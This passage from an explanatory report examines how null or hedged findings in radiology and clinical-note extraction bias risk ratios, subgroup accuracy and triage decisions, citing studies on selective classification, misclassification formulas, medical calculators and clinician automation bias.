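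The most common reason the radiologists gave for uncertainty was gas in the bowel, and only 9 of the 210 uncertain reports involved a borderline finding. Many of the rest described scans that hadn't shown the organ properly. If a database recorded all of these as null, dropping the nulls would remove far more of the children who came at night than of those who came at other times.

Pregnancy can have a similar effect. *Rate of Nondiagnostic Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiograms (CTPAs)* found that CT scans for blood clots in the lungs were more often inconclusive in women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Changes in blood flow make it harder to time the contrast dye, and breathlessness can make it harder to hold still.

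Some evidence points to a difference by race, although it comes from hospital admission notes, not imaging reports. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found that notes about Black patients had 21% higher odds of containing language expressing doubt than notes about White patients. Some of those words, such as "claims", cast doubt on the patient's account, not on a finding. The odds of containing epistemic modality, wording that marks how certain the writer is, were 27% higher. This wording is closer to hedging, but the result doesn't show that radiologists hedge more about Black patients.

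### Gaps that model confidence adds

A system that also returns null when the model's confidence is low can create further differences between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but accuracy for the groups where it was lowest often rose little or fell.

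In one dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Another dataset tested whether models could recognise a pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have an effusion but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. As the model abstained more, accuracy for the worst group in this dataset sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups contained a disproportionate number of confident errors, which a confidence threshold doesn't remove.

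*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls passing uncertain cases to people "far from a neutral fix", because models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. A rule that sets fields to null based only on the report's wording avoids this problem but still reproduces any differences in how radiologists hedge.

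### Missed cases and the risk ratio

The best research argument for recording only definite findings comes from studies that compare two groups. Suppose researchers want to know whether liver metastases are more common with drug A than with drug B. They divide the risk with drug A by the risk with drug B to get a risk ratio. If the extracted data miss half the metastases in both groups, both risks halve and the ratio stays the same.

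*Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* gives the formula for the risk that researchers will observe. R is the true risk, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity:

observed risk = R × Se + (1 − R) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts the real cases that the system found, and the second counts the false positives. With perfect specificity, the second term is zero. The observed ratio for groups A and B is then:

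observed ratio = (R_A × Se_A) / (R_B × Se_B) = true ratio × (Se_A / Se_B)

If sensitivity is the same in both groups, it cancels out, however low it is.

False positives don't cancel out, because they add a similar amount to both risks and so pull the ratio towards 1. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with true risks of 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, researchers would observe a ratio of only 1.46.

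For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises in its guidance on studies based on health records that high specificity may matter more than high sensitivity when estimating a risk ratio. *Exploring the potential of German claims data to identify incident lung cancer* prioritized specificity for the same reason in its method for finding new lung cancer patients in insurance data.

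The invented reports show how large the effect can be. Let the 1,000 patients be those on drug A, with a true risk of 21%, and suppose another 1,000 patients on drug B have a true risk of 10.5%. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the results are:

| Handling of hedged findings | Observed risk, drug A | Observed risk, drug B | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as no | 10% | 5% | 2.00 |
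| "Likely" as yes, "possible" as no | 20% | 11.3% | 1.78 |
| Both as yes | 30% | 20.7% | 1.45 |

The rule that gave the worst estimate of the prevalence of metastases gives the correct ratio, so a researcher who needs both numbers would want to handle the hedges differently for each.

This argument supports counting hedged findings as no, which is slightly different from dropping the patients with nulls. Dropping them also changes the number of patients in each group, so the observed ratio becomes 2.11. The difference is smaller for rare diseases. An odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease instead of the risks, would still be correct after dropping these patients, as long as radiologists hedge similar shares of real and false findings in both groups.

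Although the ratio is correct, the researchers would observe a difference in risk between the drugs of only 5 percentage points instead of the true 10.5, so they would underestimate how many patients the difference affects. They would also have 150 metastases to analyse instead of 315, which makes the estimate less precise. The FDA notes that sensitivity still matters for precision.

### When the ratio goes wrong

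The argument depends on equal sensitivity in the two groups, and hedging can easily break that condition. Suppose that radiologists state 48% of the metastases outright in patients on drug A, as before, but 80% in patients on drug B. With hedges counted as no, the true ratio of 2 becomes:

2 × (0.476 / 0.8) = 1.19

The researchers would find almost no difference between the drugs. If the true risk were the same for both, they would observe a ratio of 0.60 and might conclude that drug A prevents metastases.

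Radiologists may hedge more around sites treated with radiotherapy, as Pijanowski and colleagues suggested. A study that compared radiotherapy with surgery and counted only definite recurrences could therefore miss more recurrences after radiotherapy, which would make radiotherapy look better than it is. Comparing a younger group with an older one could cause the same problem.

The extraction model's errors can also differ between groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses the example of a researcher who has an LLM search records for side effects of a new antibiotic. The result can be biased if the LLM's error rate differs between patients on the new drug and those on the comparison drug, or varies with length of hospital stay. Different LLMs make different errors, so changing the model can change the size and direction of the bias.

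Perfect specificity is hard to achieve even when reports are not hedged. In the Bangkok study, 17 of the 352 patients with positive reports didn't have appendicitis, so counting only positive reports gave a specificity of 97.1% and a sensitivity of 85.2%. With those figures, true risks of 10% and 5% would produce an observed risk ratio of 1.59 instead of 2. Emptying the hedged fields would not remove these false positives, because they come from definite reports.

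Researchers can correct for some of this if they measure the errors. With perfect specificity, dividing the observed risk by the sensitivity gives the true risk, so 10% divided by 0.476 returns the original 21%. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a fuller method that also accounts for false positives and uncertainty about the error rates. But researchers have to check a sample of records in each group to know whether sensitivity is the same across groups, because assuming that it is would bring back the original problem.

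### Silence treated as normal

Doctors also make decisions about individual patients from incomplete notes, where it is easier to measure the effect of treating missing information as a "no". *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested this effect with six medical calculators. HEART estimates risk in patients with chest pain, CURB-65 estimates the severity of pneumonia, and qSOFA estimates the risk from a suspected infection. PERC and Wells help doctors decide whether to look for a blood clot in the lungs, and Cockcroft-Gault estimates kidney function for drug doses.

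Each calculator turns several facts into a category such as low or high risk. MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of how well LLMs use these calculators, treats a fact that the note doesn't mention as absent or normal. A patient whose note doesn't mention coughing up blood therefore gets the same score as one whose doctor asked and recorded that there was none.

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician in Chile, instead had an LLM label each fact as present, absent or unknown and quote the evidence. Ordinary code then worked out every score that was still possible. If they all fell in the same category, the unknown facts didn't matter. Otherwise, the code prompted the doctor only for facts that could change the category, one question at a time.

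On the HEART score, for instance, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose a patient has 2 points and the note has no result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage that can add up to 2 points. The final score could be anywhere from 2 to 4, so the code prompts for the result. If the patient had 0 points, the score could be at most 2, and the code wouldn't need the result.

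The main test used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each calculator. Vera Zúñiga left out each fact with a probability of 30% and then selected cases so that the notes settled the category in exactly half of them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, and a program played the doctor who answered the questions. An LLM agent, Claude Opus 5.5, also tried the whole task by itself. Under-triage means putting a patient in a lower-risk category than the correct one:

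| Method | Accuracy | Questions per case | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Ask about every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only decisive questions | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| LLM agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Treating missing facts as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category. Asking only the questions that could change the result avoided nearly all of those errors, and took about half as many questions as asking about every missing fact. The agent did just as well here, though 9.5% of its questions couldn't have changed the result.

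A method can be more accurate overall and still under-triage more patients. In another test, the simulated doctor couldn't answer 10% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 5%. Treating missing facts as normal then had the highest accuracy of these four methods, 88.0%, compared with 87.0% for asking only decisive questions. It scored well because it asked few questions and so rarely failed to get an answer, but it under-triaged 8.4% of patients. The method that asked only decisive questions under-triaged 0.3%, because it assumed the highest remaining risk whenever it couldn't get an answer.

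Treating missing facts as normal becomes less accurate as notes leave out more. In a further test with perfect extraction, it was 96% accurate when notes omitted 10% of the facts and 82% accurate when they omitted half.

Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published case reports, using five of the calculators. Of these reports, 52% contained enough information to determine the category, including 90% of those for PERC and 13% of those for HEART. Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category in 69% of all reports and 22% of those for HEART.

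The exact rates may not hold in a hospital. The synthetic notes are cleaner than real ones, a program plays the doctor, and one physician reviewed the assumptions behind the cases. The case reports are real, but nobody could ask the people who wrote them for the missing facts.

The study examined facts that the notes left out altogether, like the unmentioned adrenal nodule in the invented CT report, rather than hedged findings. A "likely" metastasis is more probable than an unmentioned one, so reading a null as "no" would probably be wrong more often for hedged findings.

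The method could also work for hedges. A system can treat "likely liver metastasis" as unknown and test whether yes and no would lead to the same decision. If a trial excludes anyone with a metastasis and the report also describes a definite one in the bones, the patient is ineligible either way, so nobody needs to resolve the liver finding.

### People who receive a null

Doctors can read an abstention as "no" even when told not to. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems and chose treatments. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three. An AI system gave a prediction for each condition. In one group, it withheld the predictions most likely to mislead and displayed a message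 that the model "defers to you".

The clinicians in this group had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Even so, they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Unnecessary treatment stayed about the same, at 41% and 40%. Withholding wrong predictions was still somewhat better than showing them. Overall accuracy was 62% without AI, 55% when the wrong predictions were withheld, and 50% when they were shown.

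Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, or may have paid more attention to conditions with a visible prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. They advise against treating this kind of abstention as a default safety mechanism.

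The experiment involved predictions about a diagnosis, not fields extracted from a report, and the clinicians could see the full case. A doctor who sees an empty metastasis field has less information than they did, unless the system also displays the radiologist's words.

### Review queues

Having a person check every null avoids misreading it but takes staff time. In the invented example, staff would have to check 200 of the 1,000 reports. At the Basel coders' pace of two minutes per report, checking the 19,922 CT reports that Jo and colleagues' system labelled uncertain would take about 660 hours. That is roughly four months of work for one full-time employee, which a large hospital could manage.

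*Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, by Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, describes a search for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which diagnosis codes often miss. The team searched BIFAP, a Spanish database with more than 2 billion free-text records on 30 million patients. They first used more than 70 search patterns to find relevant text, then trained two kinds of model on 5,040 passages that experts had checked.

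A fast model classified each record, and the system passed the 9% with low confidence to a slower LLM or a human reviewer. Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues call manual review at that rate "currently unfeasible" for 2 billion records. If the 9% applied to all of them, reviewers would have to read 180 million records, which at ten seconds each would take one person about 280 years of full-time work. The number to review may be much smaller, because the search patterns had already filtered the records.

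The team proposes having another LLM check the uncertain cases. That could help when the first model misread a clear note, since BIFAP's 9% reflects the model's uncertainty. It is less useful when the clinician was uncertain, because both models would be reading the same hedge, such as "likely liver metastasis".

Human reviewers who see only the report have the same difficulty. For example, 119 appendicitis reports stayed uncertain after rereading. To settle these, a reviewer needs a biopsy result, a later scan or a call to the doctor. Looking for this evidence takes longer than rereading, and it may not exist yet.

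Hospitals can shorten the queue by checking only the nulls that could change a decision, as Vera Zúñiga's code does. Researchers who only need to know how common a finding is can check a random sample. If they followed up 50 of the 200 nulls in the invented example, they would usually estimate a share of about 19% to 23%, close to the true 21%. They still wouldn't know which of the other 150 patients had a metastasis, so a sample can't replace full review when the field affects a patient's care.
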